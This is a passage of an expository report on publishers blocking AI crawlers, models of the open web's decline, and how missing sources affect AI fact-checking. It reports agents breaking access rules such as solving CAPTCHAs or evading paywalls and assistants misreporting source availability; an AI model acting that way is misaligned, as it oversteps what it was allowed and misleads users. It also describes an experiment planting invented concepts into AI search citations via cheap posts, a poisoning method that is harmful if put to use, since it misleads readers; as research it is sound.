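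The kind of organisation probably matters too. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) followed 8,082 rated news domains. Newspapers made up 26% of them, but between 47% and 96% of those that barred an AI platform, depending on the platform. Newspapers have articles to sell, and often a parent company that sets one policy for all its titles. The three most restrictive sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found, each of which barred 54 names, belong to the same American newspaper group. Counting such sites as independent cases overstates the evidence.

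Predicting which sites will close to AI crawlers depends on knowing why sites block or allow them, though readers of AI answers may not care whether a newspaper blocked crawlers because it is accurate or because it has lawyers. If misinformation sites stay open mainly because nobody has changed their settings, a new default at a large hosting company could close many of them within weeks.

### How closures change the mix of open sites

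Among sites with a robots.txt file, reputable sites outnumbered misinformation sites by 3,179 to 493, or about 6.4 to 1. Removing the 1,908 reputable and 45 misinformation sites that barred at least one AI crawler leaves

(3,179 − 1,908) ÷ (493 − 45) = 1,271 ÷ 448 = 2.8

or about 2.8 to 1. Misinformation sites have gone from 13% of the list to 26%. The same result follows from multiplying the original ratio by 0.400 ÷ 0.909, the shares of the two groups that barred nothing. This means that the closures cut the ratio by a little more than half, whatever it was at the start.

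The calculation removes a site if it bars any of 63 crawler names, so the resulting mix doesn't match what any single AI system can access. If only the sites that bar GPTBot are removed, the ratio in the May 2025 files is about 3.2 to 1. The calculation also leaves out sites without a robots.txt file, which are open to all crawlers and more common in the misinformation group. Including them changes the ratios to 4.9 to 1 before the closures and 2.2 to 1 after. The starting ratio also depends on which outlets the reviewers rated and on the decision to leave out those rated in the middle.

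More importantly, AI systems don't pick sites at random from a list, and they use some sites far more than others.

Zhou and colleagues measured both the pool of sites available to AI products and how the products use it. They counted a site as closed to a product only if it blocked that product's search crawler or user-triggered fetcher. The one exception was Google-Extended, which they included because it also governs grounding. They weighted each site by its 2022 search traffic, so that the average would change only when sites closed. By December 2025, the pools open to ChatGPT and Perplexity had become less factual, while Gemini's had hardly changed.

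Yet in 2025, AI products sent readers to more factual news sites than ordinary search did. On a scale from 0 (most factual) to 10 (least factual), referrals averaged between 1.68 and 2.18 for the five AI products and 2.50 for ordinary search. Academic journals received 10% to 16% of the AI products' referrals, compared with 1.7% of those from ordinary search.

Perplexity provided enough data to study what happens when a publisher blocks Perplexity's crawlers. Such a publisher lost 46% to 48% of its visits from Perplexity. These visits moved mainly to large sites that were still open and, to a lesser extent, to sites with a similar factual grade. When low-grade sites blocked the crawlers, other low-grade sites did not gain. This selection partly offset the decline in the pool of open sites, but Perplexity's referrals still became slightly less factual over time.

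The visit figures are a commercial firm's estimates, and they record where people clicked, which may differ from the evidence behind an answer. People may also ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a search engine. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of Google's AI Overviews by Aral, Li and Zuo that found the opposite, with more low-credibility sources in the overviews than in ordinary search. So a poorer pool of sources does not lead to equally poor choices in every product.

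Training data is closer to a bulk sample of the open web, so closures might show up there first. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a filtered English collection drawn from Common Crawl. Outlets with high factual grades supplied 0.46% of the text in the 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 release. The researchers do not attribute the fall to closures. They also found that the share of text an automatic grader rates as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. Old copies also soften the effect of closures. More than a fifth of the educational text that Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from pages it is now barred from crawling, but developers can still download the stored text.

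### Why the best publishers might leave first

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, offers a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. The model has many publishers and an AI search engine that answers questions from their pages. Each publisher has a quality θ between 0 and 1 and chooses whether to stay open to the engine's crawler. Four other quantities determine the choice:

- *e*, the extraction rate, is the share of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visit back. It is 0 for a traditional search engine and 1 for an engine that sends nobody.
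- *r* is the income per unit of quality that a publisher earns when search sends it full traffic.
- ω is the income per unit of quality that it can earn after closing, from subscriptions, licences and direct readers.
- κ is the recurring cost of closing, which is the same for every publisher.

Peyronnet assumes that 0 < κ < ω < *r*, so full search traffic pays better than the alternatives. An open publisher earns *r*(1 − *e*)θ and a closed one earns ωθ − κ. A publisher therefore stays open if

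*r*(1 − *e*)θ ≥ ωθ − κ

Collecting the terms with θ on one side gives

θ[ω − *r*(1 − *e*)] ≤ κ

If the bracket is zero or negative, the condition holds for every publisher and nobody closes. If it is positive, dividing by it gives the highest quality that stays open:

θ ≤ κ ÷ [ω − *r*(1 − *e*)]

Closing begins at *e* = 1 − (ω − κ)/*r*, where this cutoff falls to 1, the quality of the best publisher.

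With *r* = 1, ω = 0.6, κ = 0.1 and quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, publishers start to close at *e* = 0.5. At *e* = 0.7, the quality cutoff is 0.1 ÷ (0.6 − 0.3), or one third, and every publisher above it has closed. The mean quality of open publishers has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17. A publisher of quality 0.9 would earn 0.27 by staying open and 0.44 by closing. One of quality 0.2 would earn 0.06 open and 0.02 closed, so it stays open.

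Between *e* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.5, the alternatives already pay more per unit of quality than search does, but the difference doesn't cover the cost of closing, even for the best publisher, so none close. Above 0.5, closures increase quickly, with the top third of publishers closed at 0.55 and the top half at 0.6.

### The point at which the open corpus dies out

Peyronnet then adds time. New content needs money, and old content loses value as it ages. If *N* is the amount of usable open content and *K* is the most that the web can sustain, the model has

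d*N*/d*t* = *n*(*e*) *N* (1 − *N*/*K*) − λ(*e*) *N*

The renewal rate *n*(*e*) is proportional to the total income of the publishers still open. It falls as extraction rises, because each publisher earns less and the best ones leave. Peyronnet expects the decay rate λ(*e*) to rise with extraction, as publishers switch from lasting reference material to live news and other content that dates quickly.

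When *N* is small, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the corpus recovers if *n* is larger than λ and shrinks if it is smaller. As extraction increases, *n* falls and λ rises, so the two are equal at a single extraction rate. The corpus settles at *K*(1 − λ/*n*) below that rate and shrinks towards zero above it.

The table continues the example with Peyronnet's values for the remaining constants: λ is 0.05 + 0.1*e*, *K* is 1, and the renewal rate is 0.6 when the engine extracts nothing.

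| Extraction rate *e* | Publishers still open | Their mean quality | Renewal *n* | Decay λ | Long-run volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | All | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | Lowest two thirds | 0.33 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | Lowest third | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0 |

The threshold is at about *e* = 0.56, just after closing begins, so the low-quality corpus at *e* = 0.7 is only a stage in the corpus's disappearance. In Peyronnet's own example, the cost of closing is higher (κ = 0.3), so closing begins at *e* = 0.70 and the threshold is about 0.74. If nobody could close, the threshold would be about 0.79. Making it cheaper for publishers to close therefore makes the open corpus collapse at a lower *e*, because the model counts everything behind a barrier as lost.

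An engine run for the long term stays below the threshold because it needs sources for its answers. Competition weakens that restraint. An engine with nine rivals would bear the full loss from holding back but get only a tenth of the benefit, and Peyronnet proves that the shared extraction rate approaches the threshold as the number of engines grows. If there are enough engines and each is run only for today's answers, they all extract everything.

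### Testing the model's assumptions

The order in which publishers leave depends on the assumption that closing costs them all the same amount. If the cost is instead proportional to quality, a closed publisher earns ωθ − κθ. Then θ cancels from both sides of the comparison with staying open, and all publishers close together at *e* = 0.5. The open corpus would disappear without first getting worse. The evidence doesn't favour a fixed cost. A line in robots.txt costs almost nothing to add, and Zhao and Berman found no loss of traffic among publishers ranked below the top 100. This suggests that the cost rises with a publisher's size, though size is not the same as quality.

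The timing also fits poorly with the model, in which publishers close because an engine has taken their visitors. The largest rise in refusals by reputable sites came between September 2023 and January 2024, before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. Over the following year, as the overviews spread, the share of reputable sites that barred GPTBot stayed at about 52%. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues link the early surge to publishers' copyright concerns and AI companies' announcements about their crawlers, neither of which is included in the model.

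Nobody has measured Peyronnet's *e*, which covers the value an engine keeps through lost clicks and in other ways. Lost clicks alone would put *e* at 0.17, based on the rough estimate that AI Overviews reduce websites' clicks from Google by 17%. That is far below the point where closing begins in the example, but it leaves out the other value the engine keeps, and the example's values for *r*, ω and κ are illustrative. The model shows that a collapse is possible under its assumptions, but not how close the web is to one.

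It also assumes that only search income from open publishers pays for new content. Peyronnet notes that donations and direct visits don't affect the choice between open and closed, since a publisher receives them either way. But they do pay for writing, and the renewal rate leaves them out. In the example, decay never exceeds 0.15, even at full extraction. If donors, universities and governments funded open content at a renewal rate above 0.15, a quarter of the rate that search traffic funds at *e* = 0, the corpus would survive any amount of extraction. Wikipedia and public statistics offices already have this kind of funding, while local newspapers mostly don't. The die-out result is therefore more plausible for news than for the whole web.

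Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, finds a similar threshold through a different mechanism. In Chan's model, visits also produce signals about which sources are good. When AI answers divert visits, ordinary search loses those signals and gets worse, which pushes more people towards AI answers. The collapse can happen even if every answer is accurate. Like Peyronnet, however, Chan assumes that visits fund content, so the agreement between the two models doesn't test that assumption.

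In Peyronnet's model, publishers can only be open or closed to a single engine. Most of the refusals that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted don't fit that model, because a newspaper that blocks GPTBot still gets visitors from Google. Peyronnet acknowledges that conditional access would be a third option and leaves it for later work.

Google's opt-out from AI Overviews is closer to the choice in the model, but almost no site had used it by mid-November. Meng Liu also tracked 423 sites that block AI crawlers and appear in search results often enough to be followed individually. By October and November 2026, one of them, Reuters, had disappeared from the overviews but kept its ordinary search listings, as a site that had opted out would.

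## Measuring what missing sources do to a fact-check

Reliable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, but that alone doesn't show that AI fact-checks have become less accurate. Losing access to a page prevents a correct verdict only if the system would otherwise have found the page, included it in its evidence and judged it correctly, and if no open page would have served as well. Researchers have measured several of these steps separately, mostly in experiments without any blocking.

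### How much good evidence adds

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine models on four sets of claims. The models ranged from random guessing to the two best systems in a 2025 fact-checking competition. Each set includes reference evidence, the passages that human annotators matched to each claim. When the researchers used this evidence instead of passages found by a search, verdict accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

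That gain is closer to an upper limit on the harm from closed pages than to an estimate of it, because it compares an ordinary search with a perfect one, and reopening closed pages could hardly help more than perfect evidence does. Most of the gap is unrelated to access. For real-world claims with evidence from the web, the best search method found only about 13% of the reference evidence in its first five results, even though it could search the whole collection. A fact-checker that loses a few newspapers to paywalls was probably already missing most of the evidence it needed.

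Bad evidence can also be worse than none. One of the four sets, ClimateCheck, pairs climate claims from social media with 394,269 scientific abstracts. People on social media don't write like climate scientists, so the first five results of a keyword search contained on average only 6.5% of the relevant abstracts. Language models were less accurate when they read these results than when they judged the claim alone. Both competition systems, which search for evidence, also did worse than a simple classifier that saw only the wording of the claim.

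Usmanova and colleagues suspect that the wording of ClimateCheck claims partly reveals their labels, which would inflate the score of any program that ignores evidence. The language models were versions of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant passages. Still, the result suggests that how much a source's closure harms a fact-check depends on what the system reads instead.

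### Where the errors arise

Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for each claim from the collection to the verdict to distinguish failed searches from bad judgements. They used claims from three public test sets. FEVER contains claims derived from Wikipedia, each labelled supported, refuted or not enough information. The supported and refuted claims come with the sentences that settle them. FEVER 2.0 adds claims that people wrote to cause errors in fact-checking systems. AVeriTeC contains real-world claims. Its annotators recorded evidence as questions and answers based on web pages, and could also label a claim as having conflicting evidence.

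The researchers checked 293 of these claims twice with the same small model, which has 9 billion parameters. In the easy condition, the system searched a tiny collection that held only evidence the annotators had selected. This collection had 46 passages for all the FEVER claims, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and one to ten questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. In the hard condition, the system searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for an AVeriTeC claim, that claim's own collection of archived web pages. The hundred AVeriTeC collections held 72,768 documents in total.

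The table gives the accuracy of the simplest version of the system, which searches once by words and meaning.

| Claims | Selected evidence | Full collection | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (100) | 81.0% | 62.0% | −19.0 |
| FEVER 2.0 (93) | 74.2% | 57.0% | −17.2 |
| AVeriTeC (100) | 65.0% | 36.0% | −29.0 |

Two thirds of the AVeriTeC claims are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66%. In the easy condition, the judge read annotators' answers, some of which state the fact-checker's conclusion outright, while in the hard condition it read ordinary web pages. The 29-point fall therefore reflects evidence that was harder to interpret as well as harder to find.

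In the two Wikipedia sets, the 128 claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes did not contribute to the fall. The complete reference evidence reached the packet for 127 of them in the easy condition and 109 in the hard one, but the system got 101 right in each condition. Perhaps other passages contained the same facts as the missing evidence, or the model answered correctly from its training or by guessing.

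Almost all of the loss came from the 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The system got 49 of them right in the easy condition and 14 in the hard one. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the subject of these claims and usually returned a firm verdict instead. There was a similar pattern within the easy condition. The system got 38 of 39 claims right when the collection held nothing on the subject, but only 11 of 26 when the collection held sentences about a related claim.

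A fact-checker will thus usually abstain when it finds nothing on a subject, but may decide wrongly when it finds only related passages. Abstaining was the right answer for these 65 claims. When a closure removes the evidence for a true claim, abstaining loses a correct verdict, but that does less harm than a confident wrong one. Closures are most worrying when they remove the page with the answer but leave many other pages on the same topic.

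Pavlíček and colleagues also sorted the errors on claims with reference evidence by the first place where that evidence went missing.

| Where the reference evidence was lost | Errors, selected evidence | Errors, full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Not lost: all in the packet, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
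| Software failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

In the easy condition, the packet contained all the evidence in nine out of ten errors. For example, one FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence showing that it does honour them, and the judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A checking rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage.

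The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled as supported or refuted, although the packet contained complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of the 33, and the checking rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. The sentence "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered a rule meant for claims about what somebody said, because the program mistook "states" for a verb. Treating every "not enough information" verdict as a case of missing evidence would have misclassified all 33 claims.

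### Claims with a missing page

The 37 errors in the first row of the table come closest to showing the effect of a closed page. Each involves an AVeriTeC claim for which the collection lacked at least one page the annotators cited, so no search could have found that page. But a page can also be missing because of a dead link or a failed download, and its absence may not have caused the error, since another page could have supported the right verdict.

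Of the 99 AVeriTeC claims that cite a web page, 39 had every cited page in their collection and 60 were missing at least one. The system did slightly better on the claims with missing pages, getting 23 of 60 right (38%) versus 13 of 39 (33%). Relative to the easy condition, its accuracy fell by 25 points on the claims with missing pages and by 33 points on those with every page.

It would be silly to conclude that missing pages help. Pavlíček and colleagues warn that "these subsets do not isolate a causal effect of page availability", and their own figures show why. Having a page in the collection did little good, since the system put every cited page in the packet for only 6 of the 39 claims. For the 60 it could do so for none. The two groups therefore differed in complete evidence for only about 15% of claims. Suppose that having every cited page in the packet raises accuracy by a full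 50 points. The expected difference between the groups would still be only

0.15 × 50 = 7.5 points

while the 95% margin of error on a comparison of 39 claims with 60 is about 19 points either way. The comparison could miss even a very large effect. The groups may also differ in difficulty, because the kinds of claims whose sources disappear from the web may be easier or harder to judge for other reasons.

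These results all come from a single small model and from claims that the researchers had also used while developing the system. The researchers also gave the same packets to ten other setups of the judge, using models from eight families. Each setup abstained on some claims that the annotators had decided, from 17 to 82 out of 215. Errors of judgement are therefore not limited to one model, but these tests don't establish how many a current leading model would make.

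### Direct signs of refused access

Naboulsi (2026) recorded some real refusals in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study of how often language models invent citations. The models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, and software checked the works they cited against databases of publications and court decisions. Another language model with web access, used as a judge, then searched for the works that the databases had not confirmed. When a spot check showed that the database matches were less reliable than expected, Naboulsi had the judge check 6,852 of the confirmed citations as well.

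The judge called 188 of these unverifiable, or 2.74%. In 23.9% of those judgments, its written reasoning mentioned that something had kept it from reading a page, such as a refusal with code 403, a cookie wall or a page that would not load. That makes

6,852 × 0.0274 × 0.239 ≈ 45 citations

or about one in 150. The rate varied by field.

| Field | Citations | Unverifiable | Access problem named | Per 1,000 citations |
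|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 3,493 | 75 | 12 | 3.4 |
| Medical | 2,786 | 101 | 27 | 9.7 |
| Legal | 573 | 12 | 6 | 10.5 |
| All | 6,852 | 188 | 45 | 6.6 |

Medical citations had access problems almost three times as often as academic ones, which Naboulsi attributes to paywalls. Six legal cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The judge also checked legal citations less thoroughly, often accepting a case after confirming only that a case of that name existed.

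Naboulsi treats the 45 as a lower bound because it comes from a keyword search of the judge's reasoning, which misses any barrier the judge met but didn't mention. The count also leaves out refusals that the judge got around, for instance by finding the same article listed elsewhere. Confirming that an article exists is much easier than checking what it says, because a title and an abstract are often enough and publishers usually show those to everyone. A fact-checker that needs a figure from the results section would meet a paywall more often.

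Some of the 45 may have been technical faults, however, since a page can fail to load without anyone blocking it. The figure shows that access problems affect the final verdict at a low but measurable rate in a task that requires little access. It can't be applied to news, where barriers are different and a claim often depends on one recent article.

### Which sources AI search products cite

Consumer AI search products use far larger indexes than these experiments and don't reveal their evidence packets, so outsiders can see only which pages an answer cites. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI products and to Google and Bing. On average, an AI answer cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 sites, while the first page of ordinary search results linked to 10.3 pages from 7.3 sites.

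When an answer cites so few sources, losing one matters more. According to Zhang and colleagues, 62% of Gemini's answers cited only one site that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, and Wikipedia alone accounted for 41% of Gemini's citations to rated sites. Of all the sites in the data, 37% appeared in AI answers but not in search engine results. On the whole, the AI products' sources were no more credible than the search engines'.

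Blocking could explain part of that difference, if AI products cite lesser-known sites because better-known ones block them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. They looked for page and site features that predict which sites AI products cite, such as popularity, readability and the number of outgoing links, but didn't include access rules. Their comparison of page design used only sites whose robots.txt allowed crawling, so it left out the sites that a study of blocking would need.

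The sites that AI products do cite often let anyone publish. A team based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai collected 17,211 citations from ten Chinese and Western AI search products in March 2026 (Liu, Hong and colleagues, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). On average, 8.2 of the ten sites each product cited most accepted posts from ordinary users. Reddit was the most cited site for both Google's AI search and Grok.

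The Fudan team then tested whether it could get its own material into answers. In April it made up a concept that nobody had written about, posted articles on it under ordinary accounts on nine publishing platforms, and included distinctive phrases and figures that it could look for in the answers. It asked the ten AI products about the concept every day for a week, and eight cited the articles. Once a product had started to cite them, it did so in 63% of its later answers and repeated planted details in 32%. In a separate test, the team paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm put up 13 posts, and one AI product cited its material within an hour.

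The effect was much weaker on a topic that people had already written about. When the team posted articles arguing for a particular opinion in an existing debate, products cited the articles in 19% of answers after a first citation and repeated planted details in 3.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that existing discussion dilutes new material.

This makes it plausible that closures help bad sources. If newspapers withdraw from an AI product's index, a widely covered topic could end up with hardly any coverage there, and a few posts might then supply the product's answer. But the experiment compared different topics and did not remove coverage from any of them, and a made-up concept differs from a public debate in more than its amount of coverage.

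Being open to crawlers was also far from enough to get cited. In one comparison, the team posted 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress blog, and a week later the AI products still had not cited any of them. So an open misinformation site that AI products seldom cite won't necessarily gain much when a newspaper closes its site to crawlers.

### Audits of AI answers to news questions

Audits of finished answers measure what readers get. In August 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR published a test it had run with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NPR put 30 questions based on false claims to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv in June, accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so one question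 was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and every chatbot caught the falsehood.

In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) found that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better overall than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Search engines have the best access to sources, since hardly any publishers block their crawlers, yet the products with less access gave better answers. This counts against the view that blocked crawlers are the main reason for false answers. How a system handles its sources seems to have mattered more here than how many it could reach, although the test had only thirty questions and the products differ in many other ways.

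Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, got less encouraging results the same week. It asked AI models about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing its own articles on them (Full Fact, 2026). Several models gave misinformation both times, so adding a good source to the web, the reverse of closing one, didn't reliably correct the answers. The before-and-after comparison can't show whether a model never received the article or received it and still answered wrongly.

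The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised a much larger audit with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. The broadcasters' journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common significant problems were with sourcing, such as citing a page that doesn't support the statement or giving no source. These affected 31% of answers, while significant accuracy problems affected 20%.

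Sourcing errors could come from misusing open pages as well as from blocked ones. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as news and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. It also repeated a claim from Wikipedia without a link. The journalists traced that claim to a *Le Monde* article and stopped at its paywall. The paywall hindered their check, but it was hardly the main problem with Gemini's answer.

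Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants each had them in 24% or fewer. Access could explain this gap if broadcasters had disallowed Google-Extended but left their pages open to the other assistants. Gemini's frequent failure to link to the sources it names could also explain it. To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to compare each broadcaster's scores with its crawler rules on the days of the test.

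Trends over time don't isolate the effect of missing sources either. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. Answers improved even though reputable sites were blocking more AI crawlers in those years. But the assistants were also changing, and their improvement could have hidden any harm from the blocking.

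An assistant's statement that it couldn't open a page is weak evidence that the page was closed, so looking for such statements is not a reliable shortcut. The toolkit that the EBU published with the audit lists inaccurate claims about source availability among assistants' errors. The same caution applies to the 45 citations in Naboulsi's study.

None of these audits and citation studies tests the causal effect of blocking crawlers. The closest evidence from real products comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that when a publisher blocked Perplexity's crawlers, visits from Perplexity moved to other sites. They measured where readers went, not whether the answers were right.

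### An experiment that would isolate blocking

The missing experiment would check the same claims with the same model, varying only whether the blocked pages are available. Researchers would collect recent real-world claims, and annotators with subscriptions to the relevant newspapers would find the pages that settle each claim, including any open pages that settle it equally well. The researchers would save these pages and everything else a search returns, and record which pages block the fact-checker's crawler or fetcher.

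They would then fact-check each claim several times, deciding at random before each run whether to include its blocked pages. In the Acme example, the collection would include the newspaper profile in some runs. In the others, the next candidate would take its place in the packet. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of run is the effect of the closure, including the effect of the replacement page.

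Two more kinds of run would make the result easier to interpret. In a third kind, the researchers would keep the blocked pages and remove the same number of open pages of similar rank. If the fact-checks got worse by as much as they did without the blocked pages, then blocked pages would be no more important than others, and the number of closures would matter more than which sites close. In a fourth, the model would judge the claim with no evidence, which would show how much it already knows. The claims should also be newer than the model's training data, to limit what it already knows about them.

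The researchers should also save each packet and the judge's verdict before any checking rules change that verdict. Otherwise they could mistake a case like the Labor Day claim for an effect of access. They should count lost verdicts and wrong verdicts separately, because a closure that turns "refuted" into "not enough information" is less serious than one that turns it into "supported".

The order of the runs can distort the results. Partway through Naboulsi's study, the judge became more likely to call citations fabricated and stayed that way, and the cause can't be determined from the data. If all the runs with blocked pages had come first and all the runs without them afterwards, that shift would have looked like an effect of blocking. Mixing the two kinds of run avoids this problem.

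The number of claims needed depends on how often restoring a page changes the outcome. Let *b* be the share of claims that a restored page turns from wrong to right, and *c* the share that it turns from right to wrong. With one run of each kind per claim, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level takes about

*n* = 7.84 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] ÷ (*b* − *c*)²

claims. Suppose that a fifth of all claims have a blocked page among their candidates, and that restoring it corrects 40% of the verdicts on those claims and spoils 15%. Accuracy on the affected claims rises by 25 points. Over all claims, *b* is 0.08 and *c* is 0.03, so accuracy rises by 5 points and *n* is about 340.

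Random variation raises *n*, the number of claims needed. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same system twice on the full collections, 21 of the 293 verdicts (about 7%) switched between right and wrong, although the judge received the same evidence for all but one claim. Adding 3.5 points to both *b* and *c* to allow for this raises *n* to about 560. A test with 100 claims, the size of their AVeriTeC sample, could reliably detect only effects of about 11 points or more.

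Studying only the affected claims would take less work. For those claims, *b* is 0.435 and *c* is 0.185 with the same allowance, so about 70 are enough. Finding 70 would require screening about 350, but screening takes only a search and an access check, and it also shows what share of claims closures affect. Multiplying that share by the effect on the affected claims gives the overall loss, which here is 0.2 × 25 = 5 points.

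An experiment on saved pages can't show what a commercial product would do, because outsiders don't control its index. Publishers could test that themselves. A newspaper could choose half of its new articles at random, let AI search crawlers read only those, and then ask several assistants questions answered by the articles in each half. The articles would have to be new because a product may have kept copies of old ones. The newspaper would also have to wait before asking, since the Fudan team's posts took from one day to more than five to appear in citations. Other outlets would repeat some of the blocked stories, which would shrink the difference between the halves, but that also happens when publishers block crawlers outside an experiment.

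The public broadcasters are well placed to try this because they control their own sites and already have journalists trained to grade the answers. The EBU has also been looking for ways to repeat its audit on a rolling basis.

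## Checking a claim when sources cannot be opened

Until somebody runs that experiment, fact-checkers won't know how many correct verdicts they miss because they can't open a page. They can still avoid treating a blocked page as evidence for or against a claim. The procedure is much the same whether a person or a program does the checking.

Before searching, the checker splits the claim into parts and notes what kind of document would settle each one. Otherwise, the checker will end up checking only what the accessible pages happen to cover. Splitting the claim also allows a partial verdict, since abstaining can be right for one part of a question and wrong for another (*When the Knowledge Runs Out*, 2026).

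### Recording what each fetch returned

The checker should log every attempt to open a page, and the server's status code alone makes a poor log. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a simple downloading program. Of these, 60.2% came back with code 200, which means success, but 20.9% of the successes lacked the page's main content. The program had received an error page, a bot check, a fragment, or an empty frame that a script was meant to fill. The share of requests that returned a usable page was therefore

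0.602 × (1 − 0.209) = 0.476

or slightly less than half. A language model sorted the responses, and a closer review of a sample suggests that it overcounted the bad ones somewhat.

Simple checks find most of these false successes. Zhang's best combination of checks flagged a response if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, if the site had redirected an inner page to its home page, or if the response closely resembled what the site returned for a made-up address. It caught 86% of the unusable responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones. Detecting paywalls also requires checking the page's wording. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes a research agent that looks for phrases such as "subscription required" and labels the page as paywalled, login-only, download-only or dependent on scripts.

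For each attempt, the log should give the address, the time, the name the program sent, the status code and what actually came back. The checker can then assign one of four outcomes:

- Nothing found. The search returned no page that could settle the point. The log should name the search engine and the queries, because a page that blocks the search crawler never appears in the results.
- Found but not read. The server refused, a paywall hid the text, robots.txt told the program to stay away, or the page failed to load.
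- Read and silent. The checker had the full text, and it doesn't address the point.
- Read and relevant. The full text supports or contradicts the claim.

"Nothing found" is as close as a checker can get to "no source exists", which no search can prove.

### Why one label for all of them misleads

If a system returns "not enough information" for each of the first three outcomes, readers can't tell them apart and will probably assume that somebody examined the evidence and found it inconclusive. The checker also loses track of whether to search elsewhere because nothing turned up, seek access because a page was blocked, or look for another kind of source because the page didn't address the claim.

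Zhang measured how large the resulting error can be by rechecking claims against web pages that had supported them in 2023. When Zhang treated every response with code 200 as the page itself, 21.9% of the sources seemed to have stopped supporting their claims. The figure fell to 5.8% when Zhang excluded unusable responses. In 217 of the 274 apparent losses, the program had never properly received the page.

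In Naboulsi's study of invented citations, an automatic database lookup agreed with a human on only 46% of a small sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works missing from its databases.

Leaving unread pages out of the count can skew an audit, because refusals are not random. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tried to read 396,670 addresses that AI systems had cited and succeeded with 58.3% of them. Forums failed most often and news sites least. The low failure rate for news may be because AI systems mostly cite the news sites that are open to them. An audit of only the readable pages will therefore underrepresent forums. Pavlíček and colleagues handle this better by counting technical failures as a separate outcome, never as abstentions.

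A model can score well at answering "not enough information" when evidence is missing and still fail to recognise inadequate evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a model to give this answer using examples with a placeholder in place of the evidence. It scored perfectly on new examples of the same kind. But when they gave it 54 scientific claims with passages that were on the subject but didn't settle the claim, it got all 54 wrong, mostly by calling the claims supported.

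### Lawful substitutes for a closed page

When a page is blocked, the checker looks for another lawful way to get the same information. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the alternatives by how they relate to the blocked page. A copy has the same text, like a journal article that its author has deposited in a university repository. Another version may differ, as a preprint often does from the published paper. A look-alike shares only a title or topic, or has no clear origin. The checker should use a copy if there is one. Otherwise it may use another version and say so. If only look-alikes remain, it should report the barrier or ask the user for help.

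Their rules forbid solving a CAPTCHA, extracting text from behind a paywall, ignoring robots.txt and giving a false name. A user may log in with their own account.

AI agents don't follow these access rules reliably. In one test, the search results were deliberately filled with look-alikes, and average success across thirteen models fell from 89.4% without barriers to 43.7% with them. The models did better on barriers recorded from real websites, with a success rate of 63.4%, but they broke the access rules in 17.7% of attempts. This is a good reason to enforce the rules in the software that sends the requests instead of relying on the model to follow them.

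| Substitute | Coverage | Delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia's bulk downloads | Wikipedia's text and Wikidata's facts | Up to several weeks | Missing recent corrections |
| Wikimedia's interfaces for programs | The same pages, including old versions | Almost none | Fresh errors; articles that rest on the closed report |
| Open-access papers | Varies widely by field | None for many preprints; sometimes months for accepted manuscripts | Figures that changed before publication |
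| Public records | What officials, courts and companies must publish | Days to more than a year | A filing proves what somebody filed, not that it is true |
| Published fact-checks | Claims that a fact-checker chose to examine | Usually days or longer | Matching a similar but different claim |
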